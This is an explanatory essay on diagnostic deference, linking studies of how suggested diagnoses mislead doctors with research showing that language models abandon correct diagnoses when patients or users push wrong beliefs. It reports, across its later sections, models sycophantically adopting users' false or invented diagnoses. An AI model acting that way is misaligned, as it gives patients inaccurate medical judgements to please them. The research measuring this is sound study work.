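# What clinician debiasing trials predict about correcting deference in diagnostic AI

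## How a wrong suggestion misleads doctors and diagnostic models

Doctors usually hear or read a suggested diagnosis before they make their own. It may come from the patient, a colleague's letter or, increasingly, an AI system. These suggestions usually help, but when one is wrong, doctors tend to accept it more readily than the findings justify. Since about 2000, medical educators have tried to correct this and related errors with courses, checklists and set routines. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, now propose diagnoses too. They have a similar weakness, and the people who build or buy them have to work out how to correct it.

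Suppose a 24-year-old woman arrives at a surgical unit with vomiting and pain low on the right side of her abdomen. Her general practitioner (GP) has written "appendicitis" in the referral letter. In fact, one of her ovaries has twisted and cut off its own blood supply (ovarian torsion), and she may lose the ovary if nobody operates in time. The two conditions look much alike in the first hours, but her pain began suddenly and has come and gone in waves. It did not start around the navel and then move, as appendicitis pain often does. A surgeon who reads the letter before examining her may record the tenderness, skip the question about how the pain began, and plan to remove her appendix. A language model given the letter and the findings may well diagnose appendicitis too.

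### Deference and its neighbours

The GP's "appendicitis" is a suggestion, meaning a diagnosis that someone else puts forward before the diagnostician has finished judging the case. A suggestion can come from a patient, a colleague or another AI.

A suggestion is also evidence. The GP saw the patient, and GPs who write "appendicitis" are often right, so the surgeon should move some way towards that diagnosis. Suppose the surgeon would give appendicitis a 30% chance from the findings alone, and GPs write such letters three times as often for patients who have appendicitis as for similar patients who do not. By Bayes' rule, the letter triples the odds, which justifies raising 30% to 56%. A surgeon who goes to 90% has deferred, which means moving further towards a suggestion than the evidence, including the reliability of its source, warrants.

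Anchoring is staying too close to the first diagnosis considered, whoever proposed it. Medical writers often use the word more loosely. *Primer 3*, a teaching text from the University of California, San Francisco, for example, applies it to any early piece of information that a clinician overrates. If the surgeon reads the letter first, anchoring and deference produce the same mistake, and nobody can tell them apart. If the letter arrives after the surgeon has settled on torsion, an anchored surgeon ignores it, while a deferential one gives up a correct diagnosis. Training a model to hold on to its first answer could therefore reduce deference but make anchoring worse.

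Language models seem to anchor too, although the evidence is hard to interpret. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), models diagnosed cases over several rounds. Of 323 first diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (65.6%) were still not right by the third round. Anchoring may explain some of these failures, but others may just have been hard cases. The count also includes any diagnosis that was still not right after the model changed it.

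Availability bias is judging a diagnosis more likely because a similar case comes easily to mind. A surgeon who missed an appendicitis last week may suspect it too readily this week, even when nobody has suggested it. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* (2026) describes a similar bias in language models, where a model favors a diagnosis because it is familiar from the training text. Its example is a model that picks breast cancer for a young woman with a mobile breast lump, when a harmless fibroadenoma is far more common at her age.

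Sycophancy, a term that applies only to language models, is a trained tendency to agree with or please the user even when that makes the answer less accurate. It is a cause of deference, which is a behaviour. Researchers mostly observe the behaviour but call it sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as affirming a user's stance even when it conflicts with accuracy or sound judgement. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) defines the medical kind as a shift away from the verified answer and towards a user's false claim. Neither definition specifies why the model shifts. A model could meet both because it gives too much weight to referral letters in general, including letters its user did not write and has no stake in. That would need a different remedy from a habit of pleasing the user.

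### What a suggestion does to a doctor

A suggestion narrows the differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain a case, because a doctor who already has one good candidate looks less hard for others. It also changes which findings the doctor notices. The psychologist Vicki LeBlanc spent several years studying this second, less obvious effect at McMaster University in Canada.

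In *Belief in a Diagnostic Hypothesis and Feature Detection*, LeBlanc (1996) varied how strongly novices believed in a diagnosis. The strength of belief hardly mattered, but novices who had the diagnosis in mind reported more of its features than those who did not, apparently because it directed their attention. *Effect of a Diagnostic Suggestion on Diagnostic Accuracy* (LeBlanc, Norman and Brooks, 2001) and *Believing is seeing* (LeBlanc, Brooks and Norman, 2002) then brought the question to researchers in medical education.

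In LeBlanc's later thesis, *The influence of a tentative diagnosis on the identification of features*, participants named the clinical signs they could see in photographs of patients or on electrocardiogram (ECG) strips, the printed traces of the heart's electrical activity. Before they looked, LeBlanc suggested either the correct diagnosis or an alternative. The suggestion changed how likely they were to report relevant signs and how they interpreted ambiguous ones. LeBlanc also varied the suggestion's credibility, followed it with a rival diagnosis, or reduced the number of alternatives offered. These changes affected the final diagnosis considerably but the reported signs very little. When the rival diagnosis came second, participants did not re-examine the evidence.

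A colleague who asks "could it be torsion?" may change the surgeon's mind about the diagnosis, but the surgeon will weigh torsion against examination notes that already describe an abdomen that looks like appendicitis.

LeBlanc, Dore and colleagues tested whether paying more attention to the alternatives would help. They taught students ten ECG diagnoses, then showed them new traces, each with a tentative diagnosis that was either correct or a plausible alternative. They told some students that the trace showed one of three named diagnoses, and others that it could show any of the ten. The suggestion distorted what students saw in the traces at least as much when they had only three diagnoses to consider.

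Experience does not obviously protect doctors from misleading suggestions. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992), in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, gave expert and novice radiologists difficult chest films with invented patient histories, some pointing to bronchiolitis (an infection of the small airways) and some to a normal chest. The histories changed both the radiologists' diagnoses and which features they rated as present on the film. Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer (2014), in *Predecisional information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments*, describe a continuous version of this effect, in which physicians distort each new piece of information to favour whichever diagnosis is already ahead.

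Still, a distorted reading does not always lead to a wrong diagnosis. *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question*, an experiment close to the invented case above, compared answers to six cases with a correct suggestion from the GP, a wrong one or none. Accuracy was 59% with the correct suggestion, 56% with the wrong one and 47% with none, and the differences were not statistically significant. Results varied widely between cases. In one, 50% of answers were right after a correct suggestion and 13% after a wrong one; in another, all were right without a suggestion and only 69% with the correct one. Each of those percentages comes from only 11 to 16 answers, so much of the variation is probably noise.

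### Fast and slow thinking

Most attempts to debias doctors rest on dual-process theory, which medicine borrowed from psychology. In the usual version, described by Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020) in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, System 1 thinking is fast and automatic, and the doctor uses it to recognise patterns from earlier cases. System 2 thinking is slow, deliberate and effortful. Right-sided pain, vomiting and a letter that mentions appendicitis fit a familiar pattern, so a doctor using System 1 reaches the diagnosis within moments.

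*Debiasing and Educational Interventions in Medical Diagnosis* (Tung and Melchiorre, 2022) describes a diagnostic error as a mistake that fast thinking generates and slow thinking fails to catch. If so, the remedy seems to be getting doctors to slow down and check.

Fast, intuitive thinking may not be the main cause of diagnostic errors. Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues (2016) based their review, *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, on dual-process theory, but they warn that both intuitive and analytical reasoning produce errors and that it is unclear which is more reliable in which circumstances. Rapid recognition is also a large part of an experienced doctor's skill. Much of the evidence against mental shortcuts comes from reviewers who already knew the cases had gone wrong, which invites hindsight bias. Some researchers attribute most diagnostic errors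 to missing medical knowledge instead.

Deference fits the theory worse than most errors do. Hartigan and colleagues note that doctors in the slow, analytical mode sometimes override their own sound judgement and defer to a more senior colleague, so slow thinking can itself produce deference. LeBlanc's results add a second difficulty. If a suggestion has already distorted how a doctor reads the findings, careful analysis starts from the wrong data.

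### How a language model comes to defer

A model gets there by a different route, and both main stages of its training contribute.

In the first stage, developers train the model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. The GP's letter, the temperature and the blood count all enter the prompt as text and affect the prediction, and no built-in rule ranks measurements above opinions. Medical notes that open with suspected appendicitis tend to keep discussing it, so the suggestion makes "appendicitis" a more probable continuation, whether or not the findings support it.

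It is unclear how much wording alone affects current models' diagnoses. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), all the models were less accurate when the same clinical facts came in a patient's voice instead of a clinician's, and larger models lost at least as much accuracy as smaller ones. Having the same model first rewrite the account in clinical prose halved the gap, so at least part of the loss was not due to a lack of medical knowledge. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) reports the opposite for a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Across 400 cases in two registers, the text of the main diagnosis changed in 22, and all 22 changes were matters of detail.

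A suggested diagnosis is a harder test for a model than a tone of voice. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, six older models talked with simulated patients who held a wrong belief about their illness, and the models' errors shifted toward that belief. Random errors would have matched it a third of the time, but 81% of ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's errors did, and its accuracy fell by 39 percentage points. The accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 7 to 9 points.

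The second stage, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the language model on human approval. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer agreement, the reward model learns to give it higher scores.

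Shapira and colleagues worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. Developers normally add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, and the ideal result of such training has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Let β be how hard the training pushes. Training increases agreement with false claims exactly when the original model's agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(β × reward) than its correcting ones. For gentle training, it is enough to compare their average rewards. Suppose the original model accepts the wrong "appendicitis" in 20% of its answers, each accepting answer earns 0.5 more reward than each correcting one, and β is 2. The odds of accepting then grow by a factor of e, from 0.25 to 0.68, and the model accepts the wrong diagnosis 40% of the time. If it had started at 1%, the same training would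 have raised acceptance to less than 3%. Training therefore changes a model little if it was already sure of the correct diagnosis, and sycophancy does more harm when the model knows less.

Early evidence suggested that raters prefer agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises the best-known finding, by Sharma and colleagues, that human evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. It also describes how OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

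A later and larger analysis makes the effect look smaller. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded responses in three human preference datasets and measured how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one. The margins were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and they were often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. The researchers also found two other sources of pressure to agree. A small model trained on an automated judge's scores agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often when the judge's rubrics stressed values such as supportiveness than when they played those values down. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. Cleaning up the preference data alone may therefore not fix the problem.

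Experiments on diagnosis suggest that both stages occur. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, gave nine models 1,391 cases and let each produce a ranked differential. A simulated patient then insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without adding any symptoms. The models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a close competitor of the right answer. The two models most widely used by consumers adopted close competitors less often, at 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

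In the control condition, the patient voiced mild doubt without naming a diagnosis, and the leading diagnosis still changed in 65.0% of conversations. Such doubt carries almost no information about the illness, so a model that merely overrated suggestions as evidence should have rarely changed its diagnosis. A learned habit of offering something new to dissatisfied users explains the result better. Text prediction could also contribute, because in ordinary writing an objection often follows a mistake.

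Ping and colleagues found the same sensitivity to being challenged when they put 500 medical questions to five open-weight models. The models accepted a false claim in 2.5% of trials when it was part of the first question, and in 7.0% when the user raised it after the model had answered correctly. In the second situation, the odds of accepting the claim were 2.6 times as high for a user who claimed to be a physician as for a layperson. Giving a physician's view some extra weight is reasonable, but here it made the models more likely to abandon a correct answer.

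Their analysis of the models' written reasoning also bears on the dual-process idea. Models deferred more when their reasoning included passages reflecting on their own earlier answers. This is only a correlation, but it gives some reason to doubt that a model will defer less if it simply thinks longer.

### The remedies proposed for doctors

Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, drew practical conclusions from dual-process theory in a series of papers from about 2000. According to Hartigan and colleagues, debiasing is demanding because the doctor must know the common biases, notice when one is affecting the current case, decide to step in, and apply a suitable strategy without becoming paralysed. Noticing is the step most likely to fail, because the bias operates below awareness.

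Some proposed remedies are meant to strengthen that link directly. Metacognitive training teaches people to watch their own reasoning for known biases. After such a course, the surgeon would ideally notice when they were about to believe the letter because it was written down.

Other remedies avoid this problem by making the check compulsory. A cognitive forcing strategy is a rule that makes the diagnostician take a set step before finishing. Hartigan and colleagues give the example of looking for a second fracture on a hand X-ray after finding the first. In the invented case, the rule might be to write down one other diagnosis before booking the operating theatre. Guided reflection is a more elaborate procedure in which the doctor lists the findings for and against each candidate diagnosis, and so has to write down the sudden onset of the pain.

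Writers on checklists do not always distinguish between two kinds. A process checklist contains reasoning steps, such as "Have I considered the opposite?", and no medical content. A content checklist contains diagnoses or findings to consider for a given complaint, such as ovarian torsion for lower abdominal pain in young women. A process checklist would help a surgeon with such a case only if the surgeon could think of torsion without being prompted.

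According to Lambe and colleagues, Croskerry's 2013 review of the field divided debiasing measures into education, which targets future decisions, and workplace strategies, which are used at the time of a decision. The distinction also applies fairly well to models, where training corresponds to education and prompts or procedures correspond to workplace strategies.

### How much the remedies helped

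The best single estimate comes from *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed 29 controlled experiments with 2,732 participants. In these experiments, medical students or professionals used a tool meant to improve their reasoning, and the review counted only diagnostic accuracy as the result. I², the share of the variation between results that goes beyond chance, was 70%. It fell to 38% without three studies that had trained people with the tool before measuring its effect. The final estimate, based on the remaining 26 studies, was a Hedges' g of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29).

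Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group, with a small correction for sample size. Multiplying g by π/√3 (about 1.81) gives the logarithm of an odds ratio, which can then be used to compare percentages. A g of 0.20 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.44, so doctors who get half their cases right without a tool would get 59% right with one.

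| Correct without the tool | Correct with it, if g = 0.10 | If g = 0.20 | If g = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 26% | 30% |
| 50% | 55% | 59% | 63% |
| 80% | 83% | 85% | 87% |

Nine extra correct diagnoses in a hundred would be worth having, and Staal and colleagues call the improvement small but clinically important. But that figure is generous, because the conversion treats g as if it described single right-or-wrong answers. When an experiment scores each participant over several cases, the scores vary less than single answers do, so the same g means a smaller gain. If the standard deviation between participants were 20 percentage points, a g of 0.20 would mean a gain of four points, not nine. The estimate also covers diagnostic accuracy in general. Studies did not have to contain a wrong suggestion to be included, so the estimate is at best an indirect guide to how well these tools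 reduce deference.

Other reviewers were more hopeful, mainly because of what they counted. Ludolph and Schulz (2018), in *Debiasing health-related judgments and decision making*, concluded that most interventions were at least partly successful. But they covered health judgements in general, a much broader subject than diagnosis, and an intervention can be partly successful without making anyone more accurate. Tung and Melchiorre also counted successes instead of pooling effects, which gives a small chance result the same weight as a large, reliable one. Of their 17 studies, 8 reported better diagnostic accuracy, 5 reported no improvement, and 4 reported other gains, such as knowledge of biases.

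Lambe and colleagues reviewed 28 studies without pooling them and called the results promising. An official US patient-safety site reported this as support for wider use of forcing strategies and guided reflection. The details are less encouraging. Among six studies of teaching, the three that measured diagnostic accuracy, use of mental shortcuts or recognition of errors found no significant effect. The three that found gains used questionnaires on thinking style or knowledge of biases, and the researchers had written two of those questionnaires themselves. All five studies of guided reflection found some effect on accuracy, but overlapping teams ran four of them. Several trials of reflection and forcing strategies compared them with doctors told to go with their first impression, which is a lower bar than ordinary practice. Lambe and colleagues could not separate the benefit of the structure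 from the benefit of spending more time on the case.

Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, calculated a pooled effect of 0.38 (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52), nearly twice that of Staal and colleagues. By the same conversion, that would take doctors from 50% to about 67% correct. Prakash and colleagues gathered 44 studies of workshops, checklists, feedback and more, but judged the methods too weak to pool anything except guided reflection. Their figure therefore describes only the most promising remedy, while Staal and colleagues averaged over many kinds of tool. Reflection may be better than the rest, but the two confidence intervals overlap, and when Staal and colleagues compared subgroups of their own studies, they found no factor associated with larger improvements.

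## Measuring how far suggestions move a diagnosis

To judge a remedy for deference, researchers have to know what a diagnostician would have concluded without a suggested diagnosis, and how far the suggestion moved that conclusion. General diagnostic accuracy does not show this, because a surgeon can learn to recognise ovarian torsion and still accept the diagnosis in every referral letter.

Ideally, researchers would measure how far a suggestion moves the diagnostician's probabilities, as in the invented case, where the letter justified tripling the odds of appendicitis and the deferential surgeon multiplied them by 21. But to do this they need to know how reliable the source is, which they seldom do, and they need trustworthy probabilities from the diagnostician. Language models give poor ones. Manoranjan and colleagues had simulated patients press nine models to accept a diagnosis, and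 asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Every model rated its leading diagnosis 4 or 5 in more than 95% of conversations. Most experiments therefore count how often a suggestion changes the answer.

### Three versions of the same case

The basic design uses three versions of each case, identical except that one has no suggestion, one suggests the right diagnosis and one suggests a plausible wrong diagnosis. The results from the last two are hard to interpret without the first, because a surgeon who answers "appendicitis" after reading a GP's letter suggesting it might have given the same answer without the letter.

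In *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, Martínez and Martínez (2026) make a similar criticism of an experiment by Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues, in which patients' suggestions influenced physicians' diagnoses. The experimenters did not ask what the physicians suspected before hearing the suggestion, so it might have changed an opinion they already held or given them a first idea for which they then sought support. Martínez and Martínez propose asking some participants for a diagnosis before the suggestion and others only afterwards, adding a group that gets no suggestion, and recording which tests participants request and which questions they ask.

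Doctors who are asked for a diagnosis early may defend it later. They also remember cases they have already judged, so experimenters have to compare different doctors on each case. With a model, a tester can avoid both problems by presenting all three versions in separate conversations, because nothing carries over from one to the next.

Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) used the three-version design in the referral-letter experiment described earlier, *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question*. They wrote six letters and gave each medical intern two with no suggested diagnosis, two with a correct suggestion and two with a wrong one, rotating the versions so that every case appeared in all three. They scored a correct diagnosis as 1 and a partly correct diagnosis as 0.5. The 39 interns in the analysis averaged 0.46 without a suggestion, 0.57 with a correct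 suggestion and 0.51 with a wrong one.

Each version received only 78 answers. If those answers were independent, the advantage of a right suggestion over a wrong one could be anywhere from −13 to +18 percentage points.

Accuracy is also an insensitive measure of how far a suggestion moves a diagnosis. In one of the six cases, the patient had an ovarian torsion and the wrong suggestion was appendicitis. Only 2 of 12 interns recognised the torsion without a suggestion, and 2 of 15 recognised it after the wrong one. If most interns think of appendicitis unprompted, a letter that mentions it can hardly lower their accuracy. A more direct measure is the share of interns who name the suggested diagnosis after seeing the suggestion, minus the share who name it without one.

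Interns did search more narrowly when they were given a suggestion. They listed an average of 1.85 alternative diagnoses without a suggestion, 1.52 after a correct one and 1.42 after a wrong one, a statistically significant difference. Staal and colleagues collected these lists only after the interns had diagnosed all six cases, because listing alternatives earlier might have made them reflect. The interns spent no less time on cases with a suggestion, so haste does not explain the shorter lists.

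### Emergency patients with a label

Studies of written cases don't show whether doctors behave the same way at work. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) looked for the effect in the records of 108,019 visits to emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. All the patients had heart failure and had come in short of breath. Heart failure often causes breathlessness, but so does a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that doctors must find quickly. Before a doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse recorded the reason for the visit. The nurse's entry mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits.

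Doctors tested 8.8% of the labelled patients for an embolism and 13.4% of the others. When they tested a labelled patient, they did so 15.5 minutes later on average than for the others. They also ordered a blood test for heart failure in 78.0% of labelled visits and 71.1% of the others. These figures compare visits to the same doctor and adjust for age, medical history and several risk factors for embolism.

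The patients whom nurses labelled had more severe heart failure and fewer risk factors for a clot, so testing them less might have been sensible. Ly and colleagues therefore checked how many patients received a diagnosis of embolism within 30 days. The rates were 1.2% with the label and 1.1% without it, which suggests that the label did not predict the risk. The margin of error allows for a risk about a fifth lower in labelled patients, which is still smaller than the one-third drop in testing. Both rates omit clots that nobody found.

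The evidence that the label delayed diagnoses is weaker than the evidence on testing. After adjustment, doctors diagnosed an embolism during the visit in 0.08% of labelled patients and 0.23% of the others. But only about 4,400 visits had the label, and the unadjusted rate of 0.05% in that group amounts to about two patients.

The label may also not have been what influenced the doctors. A patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" may well tell the doctor the same thing, and removing the nurse's entry from the screen would not stop that suggestion. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?—Reply* (2023), Ly and Song agreed with two critics that controlled experiments would be useful. Hospital records can show that a label is associated with different behaviour, but not how doctors would treat the same patient with a right label and with a wrong one.

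### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

A doctor who distrusts every suggestion will accept few wrong ones but also few right ones, so a study needs to count both. *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012) measured both in 38 internal medicine residents (doctors training as specialists) at a Dutch university hospital. Each resident read eight written cases, with a suggested diagnosis above each, and had 75 seconds per case to agree or disagree. Four suggestions were right and four were wrong, and one of the wrong ones was Legionnaires' disease for a patient with pneumococcal pneumonia.

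On average, the residents accepted about 3.2 of the 4 correct suggestions, or 80%. They rejected about 2.3 of the 4 wrong ones, so they accepted 41% of the wrong ones. The paper's discussion gives this second figure as 52%, but that does not match the mean scores in its results, and the other averages there are consistent with 41%.

As a rough baseline, 15 similar doctors in a pilot worked without suggestions and correctly diagnosed 82% of the cases that later carried a wrong suggestion. A doctor who can make the right diagnosis unaided should reject a wrong suggestion, so one would expect residents to accept at most 18% of the wrong suggestions, but they accepted more than twice that share.

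Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, separates two reasons for accepting a suggestion. Suppose that every suggestion strikes the doctor as more or less plausible, and that the doctor accepts all those above some cut-off. Right suggestions seem more plausible on average, but the two kinds overlap. Discrimination, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average plausibility of right and wrong suggestions, in standard deviations. The acceptance threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. Both follow from the two acceptance rates:

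d′ = z(right accepted) − z(wrong accepted)

c = −½ × [z(right accepted) + z(wrong accepted)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. It is 0 for 50%, positive for higher percentages and negative for lower ones. For the residents, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(41%) is −0.23, so d′ is about 1.07 and c is about −0.31.

A d′ of 1.07 means the residents would pick the right suggestion about 78% of the time if they saw a right and a wrong one side by side. A d′ of zero would mean they could not tell the two apart. The negative c means they accepted suggestions more readily than they rejected them. Treating the 152 answers of each kind as independent gives 95% intervals of roughly 0.8 to 1.4 for d′ and −0.46 to −0.16 for c.

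A remedy can change either number. The table shows two invented remedies that both reduce the acceptance of wrong suggestions from 41% to 20%.

| | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents in the experiment | 80% | 41% | 1.07 | −0.31 |
| After a remedy that only makes them warier | 59% | 20% | 1.07 | 0.31 |
| After a remedy that only improves discrimination | 93% | 20% | 2.30 | −0.31 |

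These two remedies would look equally good in an experiment that used only wrong suggestions. But if half of all suggestions are right, the warier residents judge 69.5% of them correctly, the same as before, because they accept fewer wrong suggestions but reject more right ones. The residents with better discrimination judge 86% correctly.

A negative c does not by itself prove deference, because the best threshold depends on how often the source is right. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly and a share p of suggestions is right, the threshold with the fewest mistakes is

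c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

When suggestions are right half the time (p = 50%), as in the experiment, the best threshold is 0. The residents' threshold of −0.31 would be ideal if suggestions were right 58% of the time. If they were right 80% of the time, the ideal would be −1.30, and the same residents would be too suspicious. To call a model deferential, a tester therefore has to state how reliable the suggestions are, and preferably tell the model too.

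Van den Berge and colleagues also tried to move the threshold. They showed half of the residents the four correct suggestions first, expecting this to make them more trusting. Those residents later accepted 37% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 46% among the residents who saw the wrong ones first. The difference was in the opposite direction from what was expected and was not significant. Four cases are a short track record, and the residents apparently received no feedback on them.

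### Models and a patient's beliefs

Manoranjan and colleagues used a finer-grained version of this design to test models. In their simulated consultations, one model played the patient, and the model being tested updated its list of diagnoses after each of the patient's three replies.

The patient's belief came in five levels:

- Level 0 was the correct diagnosis.
- Level 1 was a close competitor, taken from the wrong answer options for the same case.
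- Level 2 was a real but unrelated disease.
- Level 3 was a problem with an unrelated organ.
- Level 4 was an invented condition, such as "Avernex syndrome".

The researchers also varied how the patient argued. One patient had read frightening things online, one could not bear to accept the model's diagnosis, and one quoted other AI systems. A fourth had been dismissed by doctors for years and was sure of having a rare disease. Two control patients had no belief of their own about the diagnosis. One asked only practical questions, and the other voiced doubt but named no alternative.

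The average adoption rate of 23.2% reported earlier covers close competitors, unrelated diseases and invented conditions. In another 19.5% of conversations, the model moved to a third diagnosis that nobody had proposed. Adoption depended a good deal on how the patient argued. Models adopted the beliefs of the patient with the supposed rare disease in 43.0% of conversations, and those of the other three patients in 12.6% to 21.9%.

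The next table shows results for four of the nine models. The free versions of the two most popular chat assistants use Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. MedGemma and Gemma share a base model, but Google trained MedGemma further on medical material. The first three columns show how often the leading diagnosis had changed by the end of the conversation.

| Model | Patient insists on a close competitor | Patient voices bare doubt | Patient asks practical questions | Adopts an invented disease |
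|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 63.3% | 20.2% | 2.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 48.3% | 40.5% | 4.7% | 26.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2% | 91.5% | 6.2% | 50.0% |

The practical questions measure drift, meaning changes in diagnosis that happen without any pressure. Luna changes its diagnosis much more often than Claude when the patient insists on a close competitor, but it also does so more often when the patient only asks about logistics. After subtracting this drift, the patient's belief accounts for about 21 percentage points of change in both models. Drift is also a fault, but training a model to resist suggestions would not necessarily fix it.

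For every model in the table except MedGemma, doubt alone was more disruptive than a named diagnosis. A test that counts only how often a model adopts the patient's diagnosis would miss this effect and understate the damage when the patient does name one. Claude and Luna seldom adopted the close competitor, but on the cases from medical licensing exams, a patient's insistence on it reduced Claude's accuracy from 60.3% to 48.9% and Luna's from 43.4% to 31.3%. For eight of the nine models, at least 70% of the changes had already happened after the patient's first reply.

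Models abandoned high-certainty diagnoses less often than low-certainty ones, but they still abandoned many. For six of the open-weight models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect, Manoranjan and colleagues calculated certainty from the probabilities the model assigned to each diagnosis before it wrote anything. When faced with doubt alone, models abandoned 75.3% of the diagnoses with the lowest certainty and 46.0% of those with the highest. When the patient named a diagnosis, the rates were closer, at 48.9% and 40.7%.

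#### Correct beliefs

Because the patient was sometimes right, the experiment also gives some evidence of how well the models discriminate between correct and wrong beliefs. Manoranjan and colleagues looked at conversations in which the model had not started from the patient's diagnosis. Eight of the nine models adopted a correct belief more often than any wrong one. But Gemma-3-27B adopted correct beliefs only 1.4 points more often than close competitors, and Llama-3.1-8B 4.9 points more often.

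The exception was Mistral-7B, which adopted correct beliefs in 19.7% of these conversations and made-up diseases in 20.7%. That gives a d′ of about zero and a c of 0.83. The model did not distinguish real diagnoses from made-up ones, though it looks fairly resistant if judged only by how often it adopted wrong suggestions. These d′ values are not strictly comparable with the residents', because when a model does not start from the correct diagnosis, the case is usually hard for it.

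Even when a model's first diagnosis was correct and the patient believed the same thing, no model kept that diagnosis more than 77% of the time. This is probably because some of the simulated patients were instructed to argue with the model whatever it had said, and the models responded to the arguing.

#### Deciding when two diagnoses match

All these rates depend on deciding whether two names mean the same disease. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" do, but carpal tunnel syndrome and cubital tunnel syndrome are different conditions that affect different nerves. Manoranjan and colleagues first looked up each name in a standard medical vocabulary. For names that weren't there, they used a program that measures how similar two medical terms are.

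Luna rewords its diagnoses, so comparing the remaining names letter by letter would have raised its apparent rate of change by 22.2 points on the harder set of cases. The similarity program occasionally makes the opposite mistake and treats different diagnoses as the same, as it does with the two tunnel syndromes. Removing the 104 cases in which the procedure could not distinguish the close competitor from the correct answer changed the main rates by at most 0.7 points.

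#### Medical training

MedGemma resisted pressure better than Gemma on nearly every measure. When the suggested diagnosis was a close competitor, MedGemma's accuracy on the exam cases fell by 17.1 percentage points and Gemma's by 31.9. MedGemma was also more accurate before the suggestions, at 46.4% against 40.2%, so the comparison does not show whether its smaller drop came from greater medical knowledge or a weaker tendency to defer.

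A second comparison is less favorable to the same training. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested 20 models on 600 five-turn conversations in which a patient demanded agreement with an unsafe belief about treatment, self-care or whether to seek help. The large MedGemma agreed in 47.6% of its answers, compared with 61.4% for the large Gemma. The small MedGemma agreed in 46.2%, compared with 67.9% for the small Gemma. But the small MedGemma held the safe position only slightly more often than the small Gemma, in 20.2% of answers compared with 16.4%. Most of the drop in agreement came from an increase in vague answers that a judge could not classify either way.

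*MedPRESS* tests advice and not diagnosis, and its patients are always wrong. A model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score.

### Escalating pressure

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, gave ten models 897 diagnostic cases and challenged each answer four times, with increasing pressure. The challenges began with mild confusion, followed by a reassertion, a personal anecdote and finally open scepticism about the AI. They measured resistance, the share of cases in which the model had not yet changed its answer.

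After all four challenges, resistance was 94.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 83.3% for GPT-5, 38.6% for GPT-4o, 16.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The Gemini models' resistance fell most when the user told a personal story, while both Claude models abandoned more than half of their diagnoses when the user first expressed confusion.

These rankings are tentative, partly because the models ran under different settings. Kim and colleagues limited the Claude models to 300 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per answer and left their extended reasoning off, while the other providers' models ran on default settings. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether each answer had changed. When the researchers replaced it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 500 of the cases, every model appeared to change its answer less often, although the order of the companies stayed the same. The experiment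 also had no neutral conversations for comparison, so answers that would have changed anyway count as giving way. In the later experiment by Manoranjan and colleagues, a newer Claude model was the steadiest of the nine.

Kim and colleagues also asked the models 1,000 research questions with the possible answers yes, no and maybe. Under pressure, GPT-5 gave up 88.4% of its correct answers but only 68.4% of its wrong ones. All the OpenAI models showed this pattern, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite. If models respond to pressure this way in general, pressure does the most harm where the model was right. But the pattern could also come from the "maybe" option, which the researchers noticed models tended to choose and stick to. "Maybe" is hard to argue against, so models would often keep it even when it was wrong, lowering the share of wrong answers they gave up.

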